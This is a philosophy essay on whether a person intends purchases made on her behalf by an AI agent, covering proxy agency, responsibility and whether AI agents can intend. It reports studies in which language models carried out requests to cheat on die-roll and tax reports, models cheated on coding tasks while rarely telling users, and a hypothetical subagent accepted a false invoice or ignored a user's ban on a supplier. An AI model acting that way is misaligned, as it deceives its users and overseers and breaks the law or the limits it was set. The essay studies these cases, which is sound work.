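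The effects of if-then plans can be modest in daily life. Melum and Martiny-Huenger combined 12 comparisons covering 2,399 adults and found that people with these plans reported eating about 0.29 of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), the average effect was 0.31. It fell to 0.18 without small studies with unusually large effects, but rose to 0.52 without studies at high risk of bias. The plans seem to help, but it is hard to say how much.

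The meta-analyses measure whether people reach their goals, so they don't show whether people who act on these plans have a proximal intention when the cue appears. Someone who agrees with Herdova could say that hunger at the office triggers the trip to the shop by itself, while someone who agrees with Mele could say that the hunger first produces an intention to go now, automatically and without further thought.

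Letting a cue trigger an act also has risks. Mylopoulos and Pacherie note that the expected cue may never occur, or may trigger the act when something the person did not foresee makes it a bad idea.

### Setting things up and setting them off

A doorbell rings because somebody presses the button, and also because an electrician wired the button to a bell rather than a light. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause. A triggering cause makes something happen when it does, while a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect rather than another.

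In *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie uses the distinction to answer a challenge from neuroscience. Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they felt the urge. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but brain activity had begun to build up about 550 milliseconds before it moved. Libet concluded that conscious intentions do not start such movements.

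Pacherie doubts that the experiment shows this. Libet averaged only recordings that ended in a movement, so he could not tell how often the same activity occurred without one. A later experiment by Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the build-up partly reflects random fluctuations, and that the decision to move comes later.

But Pacherie also argues that intentions can cause acts without starting them. An intention can be a structuring cause, which sets things up so that whatever triggers the act produces this act and not another. In Pacherie's three-level model, the higher intentions set up broad structures and the lower ones set up narrower structures within them. Correcting an act halfway through is then a kind of restructuring, which people need only when the original set-up proves inadequate.

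On this account, Libet's participants could have set up the conditions for each movement when they agreed to take part. So a distal intention can help cause an act that something else triggers, whether or not a proximal intention comes between them. But the distal intention's contribution is not enough to make the act intentional. For example, the electrician is a structuring cause of every ring of the doorbell, but is not the one who rings it.

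### The same arguments with an AI agent in the middle

The video-game player watches the target, the ball catcher sees the ball coming, and the office worker feels hungry. In each case, the person's own perception and skill supply what is missing from the intention. Software supplies it for Mara, so the arguments about these cases may not apply to hers.

Half of Bratman's argument still applies when AI agents act on someone's behalf. Suppose two suppliers are each auctioning a batch of cartons, and the auction site cancels both sales if one buyer is about to win both. Mara knows this, but she is unlikely to win either auction, so she assigns one agent to bid in each. This is sensible, and she does not intend to win both, for the same reason as the video-game player. The reasoning would be the same if she placed the bids herself.

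Then one agent wins. The claim that Mara won that auction intentionally needs different support from Bratman's claim that he hit target 1 intentionally. Bratman's grounds were that he watched the target, adjusted his aim and used his own skill, but in Mara's case the agent did the equivalent of all that.

Mara never tried to order from Kestrel in particular, so the Kestrel order is less like the video games and does not meet Bratman's rough conditions for an intentional act. Getting some cartons or other comes closer to meeting them. She wanted cartons, tried to get them by setting an agent to work, and got them in that way. Her skill in choosing an agent and writing the instruction also played a part, although Bratman does not say how much of the skill has to be the person's own. In this respect she is like the person with one gun and two targets close together, who intentionally hits one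 of them but does not intentionally hit target 1. These comparisons cannot rule out that Mara ordered from Kestrel intentionally, because Bratman's conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary.

If Bumpus and Herdova are right, Mara's lack of a proximal intention does not by itself prevent her from ordering cartons intentionally. But this is weaker support than it may seem for the view that she does order them intentionally, because their examples are of awake people whose own states set off their movements, and no state of Mara's sets off anything at 03:12.

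A standing instruction to reorder when stock runs low has the same if-then structure as the plan about the salad, but the office worker has to notice the cue and Mara does not. The effect sizes for if-then plans do not apply to her instruction, because they measure how much a plan helps a person to follow through, whereas how reliably the cartons arrive depends on the software.

Pacherie's point about structuring causes carries over best, because the distinction between structuring and triggering causes doesn't depend on whether the trigger is in a brain or a warehouse. Mara's message on Monday helps explain why falling stock led to an order for cartons rather than to an email or no action at all. The engineers who built the agent are also structuring causes of the order, but nobody would say they ordered the cartons. Mara differs from them in that she set things up to get cartons.

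The Single Phenomenon View also allows that Mara orders the cartons intentionally, since at 03:12 she still intends to keep the warehouse stocked, and that intention seems relevant to the order. But the view only makes a relevant intention necessary for an intentional act, so it doesn't establish that hers is enough.

An example from Christopher Peacocke suggests why a match between intention and outcome may not be enough when somebody else completes the act. A patient intends to make a certain movement, and a neurophysiologist who knows this decides to stimulate the patient's nerves so that the movement occurs. The patient's intention causes the movement and matches it exactly, but Peacocke denies that the patient moves intentionally, because the patient did not originate the movement. If Peacocke is right, an even better match between Mara's intention and the Kestrel order would not by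 itself make ordering from Kestrel her intentional act. Unlike the patient, however, Mara asked for help.

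## Whether intending the aim is intending the acts chosen to reach it

The Kestrel order is connected to Mara in some way, because she asked for cartons and they arrived. Four claims about this connection are easy to confuse.

1. Mara intended the Kestrel order.
2. Mara ordered from Kestrel intentionally.
3. Mara ordered from Kestrel through an AI agent.
4. Mara only caused the order.

Everyday cases show that these are different. If Mara had specified the order on Monday and Kestrel's website had been down all Thursday, she would have intended an order that never happened. Bratman's marathon runner wears down the heirloom shoes intentionally without intending to. People sell houses through estate agents they haven't spoken to for weeks. And if Mara praised Kestrel's prices at dinner and a friend ordered 6,000 cartons the next day, she would only have caused the friend's order.

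### Intending what somebody else does

Many philosophers would say that Mara cannot have intended the order, because people can intend only their own actions, or only what they believe they control. Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, disagrees, and gives the example of intending to get together with friends for beers on Friday. The friends may choose not to come, and nobody can make them. Yet a person can treat the evening as settled, check whether it will happen, turn down other invitations and send reminders. Núñez argues that a state that disposes someone to do all this is an intention, because this is what intentions do.

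Suppose Núñez is right, so Mara can intend that an AI agent order cartons. A person can also intend an act under one description but not under another. Davidson's traveller, for example, boards a plane marked "London" to get to England. The plane is going to London, Ontario, so the traveller boards a flight there without intending to.

On Núñez's view, Mara could have intended the Kestrel order, but the same signs suggest that she didn't. She shows all of them for cartons in general, since she would notice if the shelves emptied, would refuse to rent the space to somebody else, and set an agent to work. But none of them applies to an order from Kestrel, because she wasn't waiting for one, didn't fit other plans around it, and wouldn't have thought anything had gone wrong if the subagent had picked another supplier.

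### Kinds of act and particular acts

There is also a more general reason to doubt that Mara intended the order. Davidson first explained intentional action by the desires and beliefs that cause it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this left out people who intend something but have not yet acted on it, such as a reviewer who has yet to open the book. To cover such cases, Davidson (1978) proposed in *Intending* that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that acting in a certain way is desirable in light of all the person's reasons, not just in one respect.

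Someone eating a sweet can make this judgement about that particular act. Before they start, there is no act to judge, so the judgement must be about acts of a certain sort. Davidson writes that "an intention cannot single out a particular action" in an intelligible sense, because it is directed to the future.

Davidson saw that this raises a problem. Nobody sane thinks that every act of eating something sweet is desirable, since some sweets might be poisoned. His answer is that the judgement covers only what the person believes will happen. They don't expect to come across a poisoned sweet, so eating a poisoned sweet is not among the acts they judge desirable. They intend simply to eat a sweet, without the condition *if it isn't poisoned*, which would be the start of an endless list of conditions. If they expected poison, they would not have this intention.

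The Kestrel order did not yet exist at 9:00 on Monday. On Davidson's account, Mara judged it desirable, given what she believed about the quarter, to have cartons bought that quarter for at most £40,000. The Kestrel order is an act of that kind, and so are the nineteen other orders the subagent could have placed.

But Davidson's point cannot settle the matter alone, because it also applies to the variant in which Mara specifies everything. "An order for 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at 03:12 on Thursday" still describes a kind of act, since the agent could have placed such an order by email or through Kestrel's website. Yet Mara did intend the order in that variant. In the everyday sense, then, people can intend an act by intending a narrow enough kind of act. Davidson gives no way to measure whether the kind Mara had in mind in the original case was narrow enough.

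His account is more helpful about what happens later. A person who carries out a general intention is present when the act takes place. In choosing this particular sweet, they go beyond judging that something sweet would be nice. Mara never made such a choice about the Kestrel order. On Thursday morning she can judge that it was a good order, but that judgement is not an intention, because it is about something already in the past.

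### Twenty orders and one intention

Mara intended that at least one of the twenty suitable orders go through, but it does not follow that she intended any particular one. She had not considered any of them on Monday, so her attitude to each was the same, and if she intended the Kestrel order, she intended the other nineteen as well. But she could not consistently have intended all twenty, because four orders as large as Kestrel's would already exceed her ceiling, at £45,600. Since she was not being irrational, she intended none of the twenty in particular. The reasoning is much the same as in Bratman's example of the linked video games, except that the player there at least tried for each target.

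Even if Mara intended *whichever order the agent placed*, and the agent placed the Kestrel order, it doesn't follow that she intended the Kestrel order. A case from Bratman shows why. You are facing a single target, which you know is either target 1 or target 2, but the label is on the back. You shoot and hit it, and it turns out to be target 1. Bratman finds it plausible that you intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. Mara is in a weaker position than the shooter, who could at least see the target.

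Brozzo's concert example helps show what Mara lacks. One person intends to go to a concert and decides to take a horse-drawn carriage, but would take the bus if the carriage were unavailable. A fussier person intends to go by carriage or not at all. According to Brozzo, the first person has two intentions, to go to the concert and to go by carriage, while the fussier person has only the intention to go to the concert by carriage.

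Mara is committed to getting cartons, whichever supplier they come from, whereas another buyer might want Kestrel's cartons or none. She doesn't intend the Kestrel order because her AI agent settled on Kestrel and she never did. Her flexibility about suppliers isn't the reason. The easygoing concert-goer is also flexible about how to travel, but does intend to go by carriage, because they have settled on it.

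*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) discusses a case that closely resembles hers. In proxy agency, what one party is authorized to do counts as another party's doing something. An investor gives somebody a power of attorney, which is legal authority to act in the investor's name, and leaves that person free to buy and sell as they think best. Ludwig holds that the investor counts as buying and selling stocks and is intentionally handling their investments through the proxy, but does not intentionally buy the particular stocks the proxy chooses.

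In the carton case, this means Mara is intentionally keeping the warehouse stocked through an AI agent. She also buys from Kestrel, but she does not do so intentionally. Ludwig presents the verdict about the investor as the clearest case and gives little argument for it. But the verdict fits the reasoning about the twenty orders, and it also explains why an investor can say both "I sold my oil shares in March" and "I had no idea until April".

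### What the narrow verdict leaves out

Still, it seems odd to place the Kestrel order outside Mara's intentions. The wear on the runner's shoes does nothing to help the runner finish the race, and the runner would gladly have avoided it. The Kestrel order, by contrast, was how Mara's plan worked. If a colleague asked on Thursday whether she had meant to buy all these cartons, she would say yes, and it would be perverse to reply that she had only meant to buy some cartons or other.

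One reason for a wider reading is that the order came about in the way Mara planned. An outcome can also match an intention by accident. In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson repeats an example of Daniel Bennett's in which a man shoots at somebody and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Although the man wanted this death and caused it, it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally, because the death did not come about in the way he had planned. Mara planned to tell the agent, which would find a supplier, and cartons would arrive, and this is what happened. If the agent had instead broken down and sent Kestrel a page of nonsense that a new employee took for an order, the warehouse would have been just as full, but it would be doubtful, as in the example of the pigs, that Mara had filled it intentionally.

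Another reason is that Mara's authorization covered the order. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent in law has actual authority to take action "designated or implied" in what the principal has communicated to it. Mara designated no supplier, but cartons have to be bought from someone, so she implied that some supplier or other would do.

The order may also fall within what Bratman calls the motivational potential of her intention, which covers the acts she could do intentionally while carrying it out.

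These reasons are good, but they support different claims. The plan's success is a reason to say that Mara intended the order *as an order for cartons*, but not that she intended it as an order from Kestrel, since her plan would have worked equally well with another supplier. Authorization is a reason to say that she ordered through the agent. Motivational potential could show only that she ordered from Kestrel intentionally, not that she intended to.

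Garcia-Godinez (2026) reaches a similar position from the theory of proxies, holding in *Proxy Responsibility* that the principal and the proxy both intend the authorized action, although the principal may not intend the specific way the proxy carries it out. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy and leaves the wording open, and the spokesperson uses insulting language. The company announced the policy, but it may be wrong to say that it did so in those terms. In the same way, Mara ordered cartons and intended to, but "Mara ordered 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at £1.90" describes the same order with details she did not supply.

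### Acting through another and merely causing

The claim that Mara *only* caused the order is harder to accept. As Ludwig explains, people are in one sense agents of anything their actions cause, but many verbs require more. You cannot butter your bread by having somebody else butter it. But you can buy something through someone else if you have authorized them and the seller accepts the arrangement. Mara gave that authority on Monday. Kestrel's sales desk took the order to be the wholesaler's and will bill the wholesaler. Mara had not authorized the friend who ordered cartons after dinner, and Kestrel would not have billed her.

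Calderonio distinguishes delegating a task from merely activating a system. Pressing the start button in the automated car factory activates a system that cannot run without an outside command. Delegation typically transfers a particular function, and the delegator normally expects the other party to accept or at least acknowledge it. Mara's message went beyond activation because it passed on the job of choosing suppliers and quantities. It is less clear whether anything accepted that job. The legal definition of agency in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also requires the agent to consent, and an AI agent that replies "I'll take care of it" may not have consented to anything.

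If acceptance is essential, Mara ordered through the agent only in the loose sense in which somebody pays a bill through a bank's website, though even that is more than causing a payment. The subagent poses no special difficulty, since Ludwig allows proxies to appoint further proxies if they have the authority, and an agent that Mara let run on its own presumably had it.

### One supplier, a favourite and a forbidden name

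Small changes to the case make both readings harder to defend. Suppose Kestrel is the only firm that sells suitable cartons, and Mara knows it. She then knows her aim requires buying from Kestrel, and it becomes natural to say that she intends to do so. Means-end coherence doesn't strictly require this intention, since the agent would have found Kestrel without it. But she can no longer think of her plan without thinking of Kestrel, and she could say where the cartons were coming from if somebody asked.

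Mara still does not intend an order for 6,000, because there are four suitable order sizes. If she believed there were five suppliers when four of them had closed, she would not even intend to buy from Kestrel. Her intention depends on the options she thinks there are, so we cannot determine it by counting the suppliers on the subagent's list.

Now suppose there are five suppliers again, but Kestrel has won the last eleven orders and Mara fully expects it to win the next. Does she intend an order from Kestrel? Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* discusses the problem of foreseen results using a version of Anscombe's poisoner. Ben, who is paid to pump gas into a house, keeps pumping after he discovers a family inside. As in the original, he seems to kill them intentionally without intending to. He isn't looking for ways to make sure they die, and if he could earn the money and let them live, he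 would.

By these signs, Mara does not intend an order from Kestrel either. She is not trying to help Kestrel win, and if it raised its prices, she would be content with another seller.

But Peet also gives a strong argument for the opposite view. People choose between whole courses of events, and a clear-headed person recognizes this. Someone who knows an action will have a certain result, thinks seriously about it and goes ahead has therefore decided on the result too. If rational people intend what they decide to do, Ben intends the deaths. By the same argument, if Mara knew that her instruction meant an order from Kestrel, thought it over and sent the instruction anyway, she intended that order.

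Peet's solution is that intentions can involve a comparison. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*. Similarly, Mara would intend an order from Kestrel rather than empty shelves, but not an order from Kestrel rather than from a competitor. Whether or not all intentions work like this, the account describes well someone who expects the likeliest option to be chosen and doesn't mind. But it applies to Mara only if she has thought of Kestrel, and in the original case she had not.

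The wider reading is harder to defend when the person has forbidden a supplier. Suppose that Mara wrote "not Kestrel", but the main agent left this out of its narrower instruction to the subagent. The 03:12 order, now placed with Kestrel, still fills the shelves within budget. But Mara intended that this order not happen, so it would be absurd to say that she intended it because it served her aim. Serving the aim can be enough only if the aim includes all of the person's prohibitions. On Ludwig's account, Mara also didn't order from Kestrel through the agent, because an agent's act counts as the principal's only if the principal authorized it.

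People also rule out things they never mention. Suppose Kestrel is a new name for a firm that cheated the wholesaler two years ago. Mara doesn't know this, and would have excluded Kestrel if she had. Her words permitted the order, Kestrel accepted it in good faith, and the wholesaler will have to pay, so she probably did order through the agent. But the order is like Davidson's poisoned sweet. When Mara made her judgement on Monday, she assumed that nothing like this would come up, and the judgement did not cover buying cartons from people who had cheated her. She can therefore authorize an order without intending it, even under the general description "an order for cartons".

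### An unlawful discount that nobody mentions

Mara's reason for leaving the choice of supplier open is innocent in all these variants, because she wants to save herself the trouble of choosing. People can also leave a choice open for worse reasons. Suppose Mara knows that some suppliers take 30p off each carton for buyers who help to evade tax by accepting a false invoice. On 6,000 cartons this would save £1,800. She hopes for the discount and says nothing about it. On Thursday the subagent accepts a false invoice from Kestrel.

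A person can hope for something without intending it. If Mara would have written the same instruction in a world without false invoices, she got something she wanted but did nothing to bring about. But perhaps she kept the instruction vague because she thought the agent would find the discount if nobody told it not to. In that case, the vagueness is a means she chose. If the agent had found only lawful prices, she might have lowered the ceiling until no lawful price would fit, which is how people behave when they intend something.

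In this second version of the story, Mara intends that the agent obtain an unlawful discount. She still does not intend Kestrel's false invoice in particular, and the reasoning about the twenty orders explains why. That is no defence, because although her intention leaves open which act will happen, every act that would carry it out is unlawful.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave when they can ask for dishonesty without describing it. Participants in the United States saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest report always earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

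In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report for them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. The table shows the share who were completely honest.

| How the rolls got reported | What participants did | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Reported each roll themselves | 152 | 95% |
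| Explicit rules | Said which number to report for each possible roll | 142 | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to all sixes | 150 | About 50% |
| Goal only | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those in the machine conditions could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very close to those in the first study.

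The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who set it one notch away counted as a cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The way the machine used the dial is relevant to Mara's case. Each setting corresponded to a total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly picked rolls until the rolls added up to that total. Someone who chose a middle setting therefore didn't decide which rolls the machine would misreport. They can truthfully say that they never intended a false report of the fourth roll, but they can hardly deny intending some false reports, because with these rolls there was no other way to earn more than 35 cents.

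People in the experiment took advantage of vague instructions to cheat, but there was no sign that they sought out vagueness in order to cheat with a clear conscience. Participants in the first study did not choose how to instruct the machine. In the second, Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could do it through training data or a goal, but this did not happen. The researchers suggest that vagueness makes cheating morally easier because nobody has to spell out the lie. This is plausible, but their questions about participants' moral emotions gave no clear results. Vagueness also cannot fully explain the cheating, because honesty fell from 95% to about 75% even among people who had to state the rule in full.

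Mara's way of instructing the agent also isn't much like the dial, because she writes ordinary sentences. When 390 participants did the same in a third study, they described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40% did. Participants could have written something vague and suggestive, and perhaps some did, but having to find words seems to hold most people back.

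Köbis and colleagues also tested whether agents carry out dishonest requests. They paid 975 people to act as agents and follow instructions, and gave the same instructions to language models. In the die task and a later task about declaring income for tax, people carried out between about 25% and 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. The most effective warning the researchers tried was a flat prohibition of the specific lie, added to the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective for most of the models.

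Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave 420 small teams of agents a task on which they could cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. The experiment measured whether agents cheat in a team, not whether they obey a dishonest request, so it cannot replace the figures from Köbis and colleagues. But it suggests that the same open instruction from Mara could lead to a false invoice with one model and a lawful order with another.

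She would see a low price, and she might also never find out how the agent got it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents faced coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 (27%) of them. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of personal agents that sometimes mislead other people on their users' behalf, points out that the outcome usually matches what the user wanted, so the user has little reason to look into how it came about.

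The experiments therefore support the modest conclusion that a person who gives an open instruction may have no means in mind or quite definite ones, and may use the same words in either case. The two cases differ in how the person would react if the agent took the honest route. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents should not do anything that would be illegal for their user to do. This rule would make the question less pressing, because an agent that followed it would refuse the false invoice whatever Mara was hoping for.

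### What a principal answers for without having intended it

Mara can still bear some responsibility for the Kestrel order even though she did not intend it. Garcia-Godinez treats an action by proxy as two events, the principal's intentional authorization and the proxy's intentional execution. Both parties can be to blame if the result is wrongful. For example, if an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, both have to answer for the sale. Either can offer an excuse, such as that they neither knew about the defect nor had any reason to know.

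Garcia-Godinez treats compensation for damage as a separate question. If the proxy acted within its authority, the principal owes compensation to anyone the action harmed. If the proxy exceeded its authority, it owes compensation to the principal, although the principal may still be liable for poor supervision. Neither rule depends on whether the principal intended the particular act. Suppose the subagent, acting within its authority, cancels the Kestrel order too late and Kestrel loses money. Mara owes Kestrel compensation even though she had never heard of the order.

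The agent did not act as Mara's proxy when it ordered from the forbidden supplier, because the order exceeded what she authorized. Garcia-Godinez argues that principals can authorize only what they are entitled to do themselves. If I order Brian to kill Scott, I have not killed Scott by proxy, because I was not entitled to kill anyone and so could not authorize Brian to do it. Likewise, Mara cannot authorize tax evasion, so the agent did not accept the false invoice as her proxy, however much she wanted it to.

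This does not excuse Mara. Garcia-Godinez says the account leaves other forms of responsibility in place, and the ordinary reasons for blaming her do not depend on her being a principal in this technical sense. She arranged for an agent to break the law. Ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it, and she deliberately avoided finding out.

A larger difficulty is that, on this account, the proxy shares the blame and sometimes owes compensation. Garcia-Godinez's proxies are people or organizations that can act for reasons of their own and have accepted the role. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation, and it may not be the sort of thing that can deserve blame. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* holds that responsibility belongs to the people who delegate and design, and never to the system that carries out the task. On this view, if the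 subagent ignores Mara's ban on Kestrel, responsibility has to be divided between her and the people who built it.

Garcia-Godinez also compares this to owning a dog. The owner may have to pay for damage the dog does, even though the owner did not authorize it to do anything and it could not have accepted the authority. The owner is responsible for what the dog does but does not act through it, whereas an estate agent's client makes the sale through the agent. Whether Mara is more like the dog's owner or the client depends partly on whether her AI agent can intend to place an order.

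## Whether the AI agent can hold the proximal intention

Something other than Mara settled on Kestrel at 03:12 on Thursday. If the subagent intended to place the order, it had the proximal intention that Mara lacks, and she is roughly like someone selling a house through an estate agent. If the subagent cannot intend anything, she is closer to someone whose heating has come on by timer.

### What the subagent would need

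Suppose the subagent compares the suppliers and writes "Kestrel, 6,000" in its notes. On Bratman's planning theory, this choice is an intention only if it settles which supplier to use, guides the remaining steps (such as finding Kestrel's order form), and controls what the subagent finally sends.

The choice also has to be open to revision when new information arrives. *Proactive AI* (2026) draws on Bratman and the AI researchers Cohen and Levesque for the point that acting in the future requires both persistence and the ability to revise. If Kestrel's price jumped to £4 while the subagent was filling in the form, the subagent should stop.

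*Empty Commitments* (2026) asks whether an AI agent that commits itself to something will still be running when the time comes. A subagent often stops once it returns its result, which makes it a poor candidate for many distal intentions. But a proximal intention to order from Kestrel would only have to last until the order went through.

### Philosophers for and against

Philosophers still disagreed in 2026 about whether language models have intentions. At a symposium that Facal (2026) summarizes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities that make something an agent. This is a good objection to taking a model's words at face value, since a model could write "I intend to order from Kestrel"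 just because people write such things. It is weaker against evidence from inside the model, because training on statistical patterns might produce states that work like intentions.

Xabier Barandiaran argued at the same symposium that outcomes must matter to an agent, and that an agent must maintain itself by interacting with the world, as organisms do. An empty warehouse does not matter to the subagent. But it may not matter to a temp in the buying office either, and the temp can still intend to order cartons. Barandiaran could answer that the temp at least cares about being paid.

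Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency. Minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on these and revise them. On this scale, the subagent would need intentional agency to have a proximal intention, but would not need to reflect on its own desires.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a case for the middle level. It describes "language agents", which are systems that combine a language model with files recording beliefs, desires, plans and observations, all familiar from folk psychology, in ordinary language. But a file labelled "plans" contains a plan only if the system uses it as one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine a model's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations.

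*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine agency in these systems. It also warns against inferring that a model acts intentionally from the "intentionality" of its words, which is the philosophical term for their being about something. A model's words might be about cartons without the model doing anything intentionally.

### Sticking to a goal

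Some of the best behavioural evidence for intentions comes from agents that run into obstacles. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then caused problems such as missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and when it gave up, it acknowledged the obstacle. Gervais and Nay conclude only that the agent behaved in ways from which courts infer purpose, not that it "really" intended anything.

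Zero switches in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the result is impressive but not conclusive. The goal presumably also stayed in the text the agent was working from, so the agent might have kept to the goal just by rereading it.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), agents played a game with and without an external store of their commitments. They never abandoned their plan when they had the store, but did so essentially every time when they didn't. The test covered only one game, with three runs per condition, and one run without the store produced no usable figure. The result still suggests that much of an agent's commitment may be in its records. People use diaries too, but someone who loses theirs halfway through filling in an order form can usually finish the form.

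Agents can also be distracted in ways that a firm intention should protect against. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* (2026) tested how an agent finds its way across a grid. The agent coped well when the researchers changed the grid without making it harder, but irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

### Looking for intentions inside the model

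Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses five marks of intention in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* Intentions are directed at changing the world rather than describing it, can be for now or for much later, can be abstract or detailed, involve commitment, and play a part in planning. Williams finds most of these marks in language models to some degree, though commitment is the weakest.

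One of Williams's examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude completed a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. Before Claude began the second line, a representation of "rabbit" was already active, and this influenced both the last word and the words before it. Representations of other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time, and Claude might end the line differently on another run. Williams concludes that these states bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one, even though they look like planning. A person reaching for a cup has at least settled on picking it up, even if human intentions only bias movements, as Burnston thinks.

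A defender of AI intentions could reply that the commitment comes a moment later, once the model has written "Kestrel" in its plan. The other suppliers are then no longer equally likely, because every later step depends partly on what the model has already written. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and five co-authors, is more favourable to AI intentions. According to its abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some AI models.

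Dong, Zhou and colleagues found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that a model's internal states before it starts to answer contain information about the whole answer, including its length and sometimes its conclusion. This is consistent with planning, but it does not show that the model uses the information. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* because they changed the internal states and observed the effects.

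The researchers tested for three features, drawn mainly from Bratman: a goal must form before the action, allow for different means, and last until the action is complete. They gave a programming model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking some words for palindromes. Shortly before the model started a job, they recorded the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that draw on relevant earlier text. When they fed this signal into a separate run of the model, that run could describe at least part of the coming job over 90% of the time, even when the signal was recorded three tokens before the relevant code began. When they inserted the signal into a program in another language, the model usually did the same job there using different code.

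The signal lasted while the model wrote the code. The model apparently kept rereading the list of jobs and comparing it with the code so far to work out what remained, rather than carrying the signal forward from one token to the next. When the researchers switched the list that a larger set of these heads was reading, the model did a job from the new list about 94% of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues leave open whether this counts as having a goal. If a goal must be a single state that lasts throughout the action, their model did not have one. But some theories of human memory hold that people also retrieve their goals when they need them. A harder question for Bratman's account is whether the model resists reconsideration. It seems to reconsider constantly and reach the same answer because the text has not changed. But models may not depend entirely on the text. *Emergent Introspective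 Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that they have some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects to identifying intentions from internal states alone and argues that behaviour should come first. For the carton subagent, both kinds of evidence would matter. We would want to know whether it had represented the Kestrel order before placing it, and whether it would have stuck with Kestrel if a minor obstacle had arisen but changed its mind if a serious one had.

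A good subagent could probably pass such a test for the few minutes an order takes. If an intention is whatever settles and guides action, the subagent would then have a proximal intention to order from Kestrel. Hattiangadi and Barandiaran would still deny this, because they think agency requires more. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which more experiments may not resolve.

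### A definition based on reasons for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a formal definition of intent for AI systems. Under the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good when guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

Suppose that, by the standard the subagent is working to, cartons are worth 10, ordering costs 2 and doing nothing costs 0. Ordering then yields 10 − 2 = 8, and doing nothing 0. If the cartons were guaranteed to arrive anyway, doing nothing would yield 10, which is at least as good as 8. The subagent therefore intends to get cartons. The order also improves Kestrel's sales figures for the month, but if that improvement were guaranteed, doing nothing would still yield 0, so the improvement is only a side effect.

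The definition covers means as well as ends. If Kestrel were guaranteed to send the 6,000 cartons, doing nothing would again yield 10, so the subagent also intends that Kestrel send them. This result depends on comparing the order with doing nothing. If the alternative is an equally good order from another supplier, that order is already worth 8 with nothing guaranteed, so under the definition there is no outcome that the subagent chose Kestrel to achieve.

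Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which they check whether the agent changes what it does when someone guarantees the outcome. In one of their tests, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

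Another test shows that the behavioural version can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning the explosive may instead have changed what GPT-4 thought it was translating, or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm. A thermostat would also pass the behavioural test, because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents.

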